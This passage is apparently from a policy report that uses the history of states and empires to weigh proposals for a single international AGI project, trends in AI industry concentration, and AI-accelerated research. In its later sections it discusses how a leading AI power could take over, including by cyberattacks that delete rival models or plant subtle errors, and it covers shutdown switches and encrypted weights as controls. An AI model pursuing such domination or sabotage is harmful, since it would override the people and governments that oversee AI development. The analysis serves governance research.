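Division can also go too far, as it did among the rich city-states of Greece and Italy. Koyama attributes their trouble to the high fixed costs of defence. A state's walls, fleet or army must match its enemy's, however few taxpayers fund them. If adequate defence costs 10 million coins a year, a state with an income of 500 million spends 2 per cent of it, while a city with an income of 40 million spends 25 per cent.

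The Greek cities lost their independence to Macedon after 338 BCE. From 1494 France and Spain fought for control of Italy, and most of its cities ended up under foreign rule or influence. Wealth could postpone the loss of independence. Rosenthal and Wong think the Dutch held out against Spain because they could borrow against future taxes to pay for the war, but the Dutch Republic was already a union of seven provinces.

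Medium-sized states such as England and France could afford to defend themselves and were small enough that one could collapse without bringing down its neighbours. Europe came to have states of this size without anyone planning it, as war eliminated many of the smaller ones.

### Do large states break more easily?

Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risk at the University of Cambridge, examines state failure far beyond China and Europe in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), drawing on a list of more than 300 states over five thousand years. He calls a society a Goliath if one group dominates the rest through the threat of violence. He argues that Goliaths grow where rulers can seize and store wealth such as grain, monopolise the best weapons, and govern people who have nowhere else to go.

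*The Cost of Greatness* (Kilian, 2025) reports that the states on Kemp's list lasted 326 years on average, but those covering more than a million square kilometres lasted only 155. Kemp blames concentrated power. He argues that elites compete for status and take more from everyone else, and that leaders whose first aim is to keep their position handle droughts, invasions and revolts badly. In cases such as Rome and the Han, he also finds other causes, including overexpansion, corruption and environmental damage, according to Ikenberry's (2026) review of *Goliath's Curse*.

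Kemp's cases start long before either empire. *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of him, describes Çatalhöyük, a town founded about 9,000 years ago in what is now Turkey. For its first thousand years, the houses were of similar size, and men and women ate the same food and did the same work. Then a measure of inequality doubled within three centuries, and a few centuries later the town was empty. At Teotihuacan in Mexico, a more equal order replaced a priestly elite, which later regained power before fire destroyed the city.

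Kemp also argues that collapse often helped ordinary people. He says that by the end of the western Roman Empire, its people were eight centimetres shorter than they would have been if earlier height trends had continued, and that they grew taller again after it fell. He told Wismayer that maternal mortality in Somalia fell by 30 per cent in the decade after the government collapsed in 1991. The Somali figure omits much, including a 1992 famine that killed more than 200,000 people. Survivors of a disaster may also be better fed because fewer people share the land, as happened after the Black Death.

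The lifespans need similar care. Kemp's list includes China's Later Han dynasty, which lasted four years in the tenth century, so a change of dynasty can count as the end of a state even when the next one takes over the same offices and taxes. That method makes China look fragile, although it kept reuniting. Empires that conquer quickly also tend to break up quickly, however unequal they are. Kemp's longest-lived example, the Byzantine Empire, was an autocracy that survived for over a thousand years. Rising inequality before a collapse proves little unless it was rarer in societies that survived.

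Reviewers have found other faults. One critic quoted on Book Marks' *Goliath's Curse* page says that Kemp concedes the first part contains much educated guesswork, and that his thesis later "begins to fray badly". Kemp wants randomly chosen citizens to make major decisions and personal wealth to be capped at $10 million. Another critic on that page finds his remedies too general, and Resilience's *Goliath's Curse* (2026) faults him for not identifying a way forward.

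Kemp expects a modern collapse to hurt ordinary people more than some earlier ones did. Most of Rome's subjects were farmers who could feed themselves without an emperor, but billions of people now depend on fertiliser, fuel and medicines from distant countries. Some governments also have nuclear weapons, which a failing state might use. Kemp regards the world economy as one interconnected Goliath, with no society outside it that could carry on undisturbed. If he is right, division into nearly 200 states protects the world less than division protected Europe in 1700, because a failure in one country can now spread through shared trade and technology.

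## What would a single international AI project look like?

If a failure in one country can now spread to the rest, one response is to let only one supervised organisation do the most dangerous work. Nobody has built such an organisation for AI, but several writers have proposed designs, some detailed enough to show who would hold power in it.

### MacAskill's design

William MacAskill gives the fullest design, with a draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls the project Intelsat for AGI, after the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The project would build AGI and later superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything.

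Nine countries would found the project. The US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries, and companies worth more than $1 trillion, could buy in later. MacAskill would encourage China to join, but assumes the US would not accept it as a founder. He also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, although it makes most of the world's advanced chips, because including it would make China less likely to join.

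The US would own 52 per cent of the project and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that followed the project's rules would share another 10 per cent, half divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale in stages. Governments would vote in proportion to what they owned, while companies would receive profits but no votes.

A simple majority would settle most matters, so the US could usually decide alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions would include choosing the company that does the work, releasing a model, amending the treaty and setting limits on the AI's values, for instance to prevent it from being loyal to one country or person.

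The two-thirds vote would restrain the US less than it seems to. MacAskill gives the American share of the votes as 52 per cent, but that holds only if every other share can vote. If only the founders voted, the US would have 52 votes out of 67, or 78 per cent, and could reach two-thirds alone. Other governments would need voting shares worth at least another 11 per cent of the project to change that. The second condition, that the US must win the support of five of the other eight founders, is a stronger check. MacAskill includes it in his description of the plan but leaves it out of the draft treaty.

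Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). They would also have to accept oversight to confirm that they weren't making the model able to automate much AI research. For its own models, the project would hire one or more developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be. This would bring AGI sooner, but MacAskill would accept that to gain a lead large enough for the project to slow down later.

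Countries outside the project would also have reasons to follow its rules. If they verifiably stayed below the training limit and did not attack members, they would receive part of the profits, the right to buy access to some models, and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. A country that broke these rules would lose all AI-related trade.

The other founders would also need protection from the US, which might seize the project once it had AGI. MacAskill would place half the computing capacity outside the US and give every founder's leaders access to switches that shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt its weights so that six of the nine founders had to cooperate to unlock them.

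One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. If the secret key is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, two people who each hold one point on the line can find the key together, but neither can find it alone. If nine founders each hold one point on a curve that takes six points to determine, at least six of them must combine their points to find the key.

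This protects stored copies better than working ones, because the project has to unlock a model to run it. The shutdown switches therefore matter more, but MacAskill concedes in a footnote to Forethought's note that the US might not accept them. He mentions a milder version where each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those.

Members would have to replace the arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The draft treaty has no rule for what happens if they can't agree on a replacement, and no clause on withdrawal.

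MacAskill expects many details of his plan to be wrong. He worries about slow or incompetent decisions, concentrated power and how unusual the arrangement would be. He concedes that it under-represents most of the world's people, but thinks the US would probably refuse to have less influence. He has grown more hesitant about the plan because he now gives more weight to the possibilities that AI will speed up its own improvement only modestly and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this work as research the organisation does not plan to continue.

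### How the satellite project worked

The US could have built a satellite network alone in the early 1960s. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US chose partners largely to win prestige and influence in its rivalry with the Soviet Union. In 1964 it signed temporary agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The agreements gave the US 60.1 per cent of the votes at first and guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent, whoever joined later.

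Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes, which meant winning over some Europeans. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969. The US kept its promise to give up its majority when permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped its vote at 40 per cent. But Intelsat was a civilian telephone and television network, and the US armed forces used separate satellites. A government that controlled AGI would have much more to lose by keeping such a promise.

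Intelsat later competed with its members' own national and regional satellites and with undersea cables, and its owners privatised it in 2001. The training limit in MacAskill's plan would prevent members from building rivals to the joint project.

### A laboratory shared by the US and China

China would be at most a late and minor shareholder in Intelsat for AGI. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), published by the Institute for Law and AI, proposes an equal partnership instead. Goldstein and Salib argue that a country losing an AI race might attack first because the winner could dominate it. They reject disarmament because it would mean giving up new medicines and wealth as well as weapons. But copying a model costs almost nothing, so both countries could have the same one.

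A promise to share models would not be believable on its own, because either side could secretly build a better model and hand over a worse one. Goldstein and Salib would make secret work unrewarding by having the two governments merge a leading lab from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and put their AI investment into the combined lab so that it remained the best in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it into separate American and Chinese versions. The two countries would split the computing power for running models roughly equally.

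The plan depends on both governments knowing that the joint laboratory is still ahead, which is hard to know if a rival project is secret. A secret team could also start from the shared model and would only need to improve it. The equal division is also difficult because the US has about five times China's AI computing capacity. The US would have to give up a great deal or wait while China caught up, and each side would have to count the other's chips. So the plan would still need inspections, even though it was meant to make cheating pointless.

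### A project run by the US government

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends seven safety features to adopt if the US government takes direct control of AGI development. She takes no position on whether it should.

1. Technical teams report dangerous capabilities at regular intervals and whenever computing power grows by a set amount. An emergency channel reaches the president, and the law protects whistleblowers.
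2. Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run, but only more senior people can extend the pause.
3. A board of civilian experts, with binding powers from Congress, decides whether a model may move to the next stage. Approval takes more than a simple majority.
4. One team audits the project's safety work, while another estimates the chance of catastrophe.
5. A separate intelligence division follows foreign progress and plans for crises such as the theft of model weights.
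6. A verification programme develops ways to check whether countries are obeying an AI treaty.
7. A plan for automated research limits how much authority AI systems receive and how far they may speed up the work.

The fifth feature is an intelligence division separate from the developers. Hastings-Woodhouse separates them so that the developers can't exaggerate a foreign threat to justify going faster. The feature responds to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Some of its scientists later believed that mistaken estimates of German progress had made them less careful.

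Before each stage, staff would have to give the board a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the next step is acceptably safe. Nobody can yet write a convincing one for AI much more capable than today's, so she expects the rules to delay AGI.

All seven features depend on one state restraining itself. She suggests modeling the board on an American nuclear safety body. The president appoints that body's five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can be from one party. Her crisis plans include a coup by people inside the project, which the government might counter with an emergency shutdown or military force. Those responses would help much less if the president, who commands the armed forces, were leading the coup.

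### Earlier proposals

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a consortium that would go further than any of these. It would be the only institution in the world legally allowed to train models using more than 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a thousandth of MacAskill's and a hundredth of the level at which a 2023 American executive order only required companies to report to the government.

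MAGIC would occupy a highly secure site in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its scientists could go to prison for revealing secrets, and their contracts would bar them from similar work after they left. They would therefore lose the kind of exit that protected European thinkers. Hausenloy and his co-authors admit that centralisation could slow safety research, and suggest that a small network of laboratories might work better. They do not discuss whether governments would agree to the plan. *Taking control* (2023) makes the same proposal alongside a global cap on the computing power used for training.

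"CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva, usually means something milder. CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers, dates its version of the idea to 2018 in *CERN for AI*. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European institute for trustworthy AI, with Britain, Switzerland and Canada as possible early partners. The institute would leave everyone else free to compete. It would cost €30–35 billion over three years, while Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025.

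In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI its top recommendation, MeriTalk reported. The commission asked for long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, according to *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. These contracts would give rival companies more money but would not merge them or ban anyone.

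| Design | Who controls it | Are rivals banned? | How is compliance checked? | Can members leave? | Who can remove its leaders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | The US on most matters, with allied consent for major ones | Above 10²⁷ operations, unless approved | Oversight of large training runs | No rule | Members can replace the contractor; no rule for other leaders |
| Joint US-China laboratory | Both governments | No | No inspections; the laboratory must stay ahead | No rule | No rule |
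| US government project | The president and a board | In effect, yes | Internal audits and a board | Only one member | Voters can replace the president; no rule for the board |
| MAGIC | Member states | Above 10²⁴ operations, worldwide | Cloud companies and a register of chips | No rule | No rule |
| CERN for AI | European states and partners | No | No ban to enforce | Depends on its founding law | Member states, which keep final control |

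The designers mostly worry about outsiders who cheat, so they give much more thought to enforcement than to how members could leave the project or replace its leaders. But a member that could do neither would have little influence once the project stopped needing its money or chips.

### What centralising would require

Advanced chips are the easiest thing to control, because few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced designs, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the chips. MacAskill thinks allied countries could bargain for a share in an American project by threatening to withhold equipment or sell it to China. He admits that such threats look unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close. In return, allies would share the cost, contribute researchers and make the US chip supply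 more secure.

Watching how people use the chips is harder, and the difficulty depends on the limit. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a million of them would need about 29 days to reach MacAskill's limit, and data centres that large are hard to hide. A thousand chips would reach MAGIC's limit in the same time. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing power, so any limit would have to fall. Inspectors would then have to watch more sites, including smaller ones.

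Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapons material by measuring how enriched the uranium is. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a forbidden calculation in an AI data centre leaves no such physical trace. Controls built into the chips could help, for example by stopping them from running without a valid licence or limiting how many can work together. She reports one estimate that prototypes of a flexible version would take about 18 months of concerted work, and another that such controls could take several years to develop and deploy. Rivals have worked together on verification before. In 1988 the US and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to measure underground nuclear explosions.

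The project may not need to merge companies if it can hire them. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the US could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct scarce supplies and require companies to accept defence contracts. If the government took enough computing power for its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts.

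Hiring several companies would preserve some competition inside the project, while hiring only one would leave researchers at the others free to resist or go abroad. The joint US-China laboratory would require a true merger, the hardest arrangement to carry out. Its investors would have to accept two governments as partners, and its researchers would have to share their best ideas with people whom both governments might suspect of spying.

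A worldwide ban would also need China's consent. MacAskill hopes to gain it by offering profits and trade, but the Chinese government might see a project with an American majority and nine founders from outside China as an attempt to keep China permanently behind. Offering China an equal partnership would make its consent more likely, but Washington would find that arrangement much harder to accept.

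### How close governments are in late 2026

No government is close to creating any of these projects. In September 2026 the US and China agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November, Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

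On 19 November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US had tightened its restrictions on chip exports just before the meeting. They also agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side explained how this would work. Under incident channels and guardrails, each country would keep its own developers.

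US politicians have shown more interest in public ownership of AI companies than in combining them. In June, Trump spoke warmly of making the public partners in the industry (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). That month, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half the stock of the largest AI companies for a public fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). A congressional report later warned of possible constitutional challenges (IANS, *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies*, 2026). Even if the bill passed, the companies could keep competing with one another while the government held a large stake in each.

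### Several states or one

An empire is ruled from one capital, which describes a project under the US government fairly well but not a coalition. Each coalition member keeps its own army, courts and taxes, and can use them to resist a partner that tries to take over. In Forethought's note on world government, MacAskill and Hadshar give this as a main reason to prefer several governments to one. But a coalition makes decisions more slowly and has more people who could leak or steal the weights.

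But a coalition can turn into an empire. In 478 BCE, Greek cities formed the Delian League to fight Persia and kept its treasury on the island of Delos. Members had votes in a common council, but many chose to pay money and let Athens supply the ships. By the time Naxos and then Thasos tried to leave, Athens had most of the ships, and it forced them back in even though the allies still had their council votes. By 454 BCE, it had also moved the treasury to Athens.

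MacAskill proposes shutdown switches and foreign data centres to prevent the same thing from happening to an AI project. If the United States refused them, the other eight founders would own 15 per cent of an American project and have no way to stop it.

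## Would AI developers stay separate if nobody merged them?

Athens ended up with an empire although its allies had agreed only to a league. An AI developer could likewise end up alone at the frontier without any treaty, by outspending its rivals, buying them, or improving its models faster than anyone could copy them. If competition leads to a monopoly anyway, refusing an international project won't keep AI development divided, and governments will get a monopoly that nobody designed instead of one they designed themselves.

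Europe stayed divided because difficult terrain, invaders from several directions and alliances against the strongest state all hindered conquerors. Terrain doesn't protect AI companies, so something else would have to keep developers separate for long.

### How concentrated AI development is now

The Herfindahl index, which economists used to measure concentration among simulated empires, can also be applied to AI. The American, Chinese and EU shares of the world's AI computing capacity give an index of 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.05², or about 0.59, which is as concentrated as a world with 1.7 equal powers. Europe ended the simulation at about 0.2.

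Figures for individual developers are less complete. Writing in *AI* in September, Parekh (2026) put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at $517 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. If these two were the only developers, the index would be 0.52. Including Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers lowers it by an amount that depends on their share. The table assumes five other developers of equal size.

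| Combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal developers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.18 | 5.6 |
| 80 per cent | 0.34 | 3.0 |
| 100 per cent | 0.52 | 1.9 |

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the two companies to control most of the world's available AI computing power by 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a chart from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Under the table's assumptions, that would put the index at about 0.18 or higher. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 0.18 as highly concentrated.

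The index leaves out how much these companies depend on one another. Anthropic is the biggest customer of Elon Musk's SpaceX group, which builds competing models, according to Parekh's *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI. Amazon, SpaceXSI & Nvidia* (2026). A company that can cut off a rival's chips has power that its share doesn't measure. The index can also stay the same when the leading company changes.

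### Does the biggest developer keep winning?

Developers improve their models largely by using more computing power, data and electricity, which few can afford. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more computing power. Patel expects the industry to add 30 gigawatts of capacity in one year, 50 the next and 70 the year after. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be taking half of the new capacity by the end of 2027. New chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so he thinks the two companies' half will outperform everything installed before it.

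Such rapid improvement also makes a lead in chips hard to keep. A conquered province could yield taxes for centuries, but a data centre's chips lose much of their advantage within a few years, and a newcomer with enough money can buy the latest ones. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. At those rates, a company with a quarter of its rival's revenue would catch up in about 16 months.

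A leading AI developer can lose its position, as Google did. In July, SemiAnalysis ranked it fifth, according to *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese business news service 台灣產經新聞網. Google had agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of Google's AI chips and had no right to take them back when it ran short. Within weeks it also lost several leading researchers. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind modern language models, went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. Researchers can evidently still move between developers, as scholars once moved between European courts. But SemiAnalysis described the result as a duopoly, so changes in which companies lead don't guarantee that there will be many leaders.

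Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, compares frontier AI to the mainframe computers of the 1960s, which were so large and expensive that few organisations owned one. Hobbyists who wanted small, cheap machines helped to create the personal computer. The nearest equivalent today is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The essay warns that the US is falling behind in these models and that closed ones face growing restrictions. It describes central control as a political choice that people can still refuse. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a cheap model can be very useful and still be much weaker than the strongest one.

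### What a distant ruler can know

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well. Much of the necessary knowledge is local and hard to put into words, such as which lorry has room for more goods or which shop has spare stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this objection by turning local know-how into data that a head office can copy, and by letting the head office deal with far more of that data at once.

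The model has a head office and *N* local managers, each of whom works with one asset, such as a café. Managers who own their cafés try harder, because they keep the café if they fall out with the head office. Central ownership lets the head office coordinate the cafés. If the managers can't pass on what they know, they should own the cafés.

Once the knowledge can travel, the answer depends on three quantities. Coordination makes a manager's extra effort *λ* times as productive. A manager working alone would get a fraction *α* of what the same effort yields in partnership with the head office. The head office can process information about *K* of the *N* cafés. Central ownership is then certain to be more efficient if

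*λ* > (*N* / *K*) × [1 + *α*(*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1)]

Suppose there are ten cafés and *α* is 0.2. If the head office can handle only two of them, coordination has to make effort more than 6.2 times as productive to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets it handle all ten, more than 1.24 times is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this in American shops. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to direct when its branches mixed dough and gave away samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of American retail rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent, though mergers and cheaper transport could also have contributed.

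Emperors faced the same limits. Reports took weeks to reach the capital, and a court could read only so many, so rulers had to trust distant governors and generals such as An Lushan. A ruler whose AI could read every report and direct every garrison would depend less on such men. But An Lushan left his plan to rebel out of his reports, and processing reports better doesn't help much when the official who controls the records has reason to lie.

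Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect some decisions to stay local, because data on rare situations is scarce, signals take time to travel, or the law requires a person to decide. They note that knowledge can also flow from head office to branches, which can make local control practical where it wasn't before. A small firm that rents a capable model gains expertise that only large companies could once afford. More importantly, their theory concerns how much one organisation can run efficiently. It doesn't show that rival organisations will merge, and it is as consistent with five tightly controlled companies as with one.

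### When AI speeds up AI research

A developer whose models help to build their successors could turn a small lead into a large one. Between August and October 2026 the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much its models were helping. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it.

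The best estimate from benchmark scores was that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it to keep it from helping other developers, which is itself a way of slowing imitation.

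Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as observing or expecting progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. Days later Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models. METR found no obvious bottleneck to the pace rising further. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

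A leader that speeds up pulls away from its rivals only if they don't speed up too. Suppose a follower is seven months behind, the average Chinese lag since 2023, and the leader's pace then doubles. The table shows the gap a year later, measured in months of progress at the old pace.

| What happens to the follower's pace | Gap in progress | Time since the leader was at the follower's level |
|---|---|---|
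| It doubles at the same moment | 7 months | 3.5 months |
| It doubles on reaching the level where the leader's did | 14 months | 7 months |
| It never doubles | 19 months | 9.5 months |

In the middle row, the follower copies every step exactly seven months late, yet the capability gap doubles. So even if Chinese developers stay the same number of months behind, the difference in what the models can do could be growing.

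METR's evidence doesn't settle which row is closest to reality. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. This could mean Anthropic is pulling away, but METR offers two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

### From AI project to world government

MacAskill and Hadshar warn in their note for Forethought that a project that pulled away from its rivals could disarm or block them. It might also automate almost the whole economy and build an army very quickly. It could give power back, for instance by publishing its models' weights, but nobody could force it to. The danger is greatest if progress is fast, lasts a long time, and needs little from outside suppliers.

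They think a private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government. The company's own government starts with far more force, can watch what the company does, and can take it over. A project under one government faces less of a threat at home, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until it shared its models. A coalition that contained the whole chip supply chain would be even harder to stop.

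MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a coalition of democracies, whose members could restrain one another. They want each country's voting weight to be fixed so that no government can outvote the rest by creating millions of digital citizens after AGI. If a private company gets to AGI first, they expect its government to step in hastily and without foreign partners. This is the most plausible way for a single project to emerge unplanned, because it doesn't require one company to defeat all the others.

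### Can rivals hold back a leader?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks several AI powers are more likely than one. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), he argues that for one AI power to dominate, its capabilities must double in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. Training a successor currently takes about three to six months, so a seven-month lead allows one or two rounds of improvement. If each round made the leader 30 per cent more capable, two rounds would put it 69 per cent ahead. If a round took only a month, seven rounds would make it more than six times as capable.

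Millidge suspects that returns diminish, because each gain in a model's performance has required roughly doubling the training resources. METR's findings since he wrote in January make a slowdown look less likely. But a doubled pace is still far from the improvement in hours or days that older theories of an AI takeover assumed.

The leader would also have to turn its intelligence into power before the others caught up. Millidge considers a cyberattack on rival laboratories the fastest way, since an intruder could delete the rivals' models or plant subtle errors in their code. Winning elections or buying up the world's chips would probably take too long. But the defenders would have AI nearly as capable as the attacker's, and the better they protect themselves, the harder it becomes for anyone to rule alone. Millidge points out that strong defenses would also stop a well-aligned AI from disabling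 a dangerous one.

Even without a sudden takeover, a leader that grew faster than everyone else would eventually dominate. Millidge suggests that rivals could prevent this by joining forces against the leader, as players do in strategy games such as Civilization. He thinks coalitions became the main limit on empire in Europe in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, once states could govern large territories without constant revolts.

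The weakness in this argument is that rivals may not have time to unite against the leader. Suppose the leader has 40 per cent of all power and its rivals share the other 60. If its power doubles each year relative to theirs, it outweighs them combined after seven months. Europe's states needed seven coalitions and more than twenty years to defeat revolutionary France and Napoleon.

Companies also have less reason than kings to resist being taken over. Google and the SpaceX group have sold computing power to Anthropic because it is profitable, whereas few kings would have rented an army to a stronger neighbour. A company's owners can profit from selling it, so a merger is less like a conquest than like the marriages that assembled the Habsburg lands. Competition law may do more than rivalry to keep AI companies separate.

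States are more likely to behave as Millidge expects. Neither Washington nor Beijing would let the other buy its leading developers. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called China's Kimi K3 undoubtedly competitive, although it soon slipped in the rankings. American chip restrictions help keep the two countries' industries separate, but they also slow China's, which is the weaker one. Each government could still merge the developers inside its own borders, so rivalry between states might preserve only two projects.

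### Three hundred states and then seven

Writers on AI also disagree about whether history tends towards unity in the long run. When the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 largely independent states. Today there are about seven on roughly the same land, and almost all belong to the European Union or NATO. Someone who expects a single power to emerge eventually can see this as part of a trend towards one.

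The opposing view is that Europe has remained divided into several states since 1648, despite wars and mergers. Austria stayed separate when Germany united in 1871. Worldwide, the number of states has risen as colonial empires broke up, and United Nations membership has grown from 51 in 1945 to 193 now. Many small states disappeared, but several large ones survived, so the German case is better evidence for a few AI developers than for one.

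Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 that by the end of the century the world would have a single government with a monopoly on major weapons, unless civilisation collapsed or humanity died out first. None of these things happened. One explanation is that military technology stabilised, with no reliable defence against nuclear missiles, and leaders came to believe they couldn't win a nuclear war. Even the US, the dominant power in 2000, couldn't safely have disarmed Russia or China. AI could upset that balance. Russell may also have underestimated governments' ability to cooperate, as the US and the Soviet Union did in 1972 when they agreed to limit missile defences.

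The case for eventual unity is strongest if unity would be permanent. If each decade brings a 5 per cent chance that one power takes over for good, the chance that several powers remain is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, after a century and about 8 per cent after five. But if the risk starts at 5 per cent and halves every decade, there is about a 90 per cent chance that nobody ever takes over. China's unifications weren't permanent, so we can't use its history to estimate how likely such a takeover is. Deterrence and arms treaties may have lowered the nuclear risk, but the US and China have barely begun to agree on limits for AI.

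## Would one project be safer than several?

Scholars who praise Europe's rivalries usually do so because rivalry sped up invention, including of better weapons. With AI, that speed may be the danger. The Ming emperor could halt every Chinese fleet, and a central authority with similar power over AI could stop a hazardous experiment. Such power is more attractive when a single venture could do widespread harm, as a ship could by bringing back a plague.

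Columbus needed only one willing court out of several, and a reckless experiment would likewise need only one willing sponsor. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call this the unilateralist's curse, because when several actors can each take a dangerous step, the least cautious one decides for everybody. They also describe an opposite effect, in which a state that learned how to align superintelligence would want its rivals to know too, because nobody gains if a rival loses control. During the Cold War, the US gave the Soviet Union information about locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But a safety method helps only if developers adopt it, while an AI that escaped control could harm people who had no part in building it.

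### Japan and the gun

Tokugawa Japan is the usual example of a united government that held back a dangerous technology. Noel Perrin argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese, after decades of expert use of firearms, chose to return to the sword. Perrin had nuclear weapons in mind, and took Japan as proof that people can give up a weapon they know how to make.

But the guns farmers kept for use against wild animals were common and legal. In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), the historian David Howell describes how officials licensed them and treated them as farm tools. The main change was that Japan stopped improving its guns. When an American squadron arrived in 1853 to demand that the country open its ports, most Japanese guns were still matchlocks, a type European armies had abandoned about 150 years earlier.

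Peace probably did more to slow the development of guns in Japan than the restrictions on gunmaking, which the shoguns imposed to protect their own rule. The slowdown also depended on foreign powers staying away. About 15 years after the Americans arrived, Japanese armies were fighting a civil war with imported rifles.

Japan's history therefore supports a limited version of the case for centralising. A government without serious rivals can slow a weapon's development for generations, perhaps without intending to. But the slowdown ends when a competitor appears, and a western AI project would have a Chinese competitor from the start.

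### How much safety would a team give up to win?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model what happens when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first, so caution costs speed.
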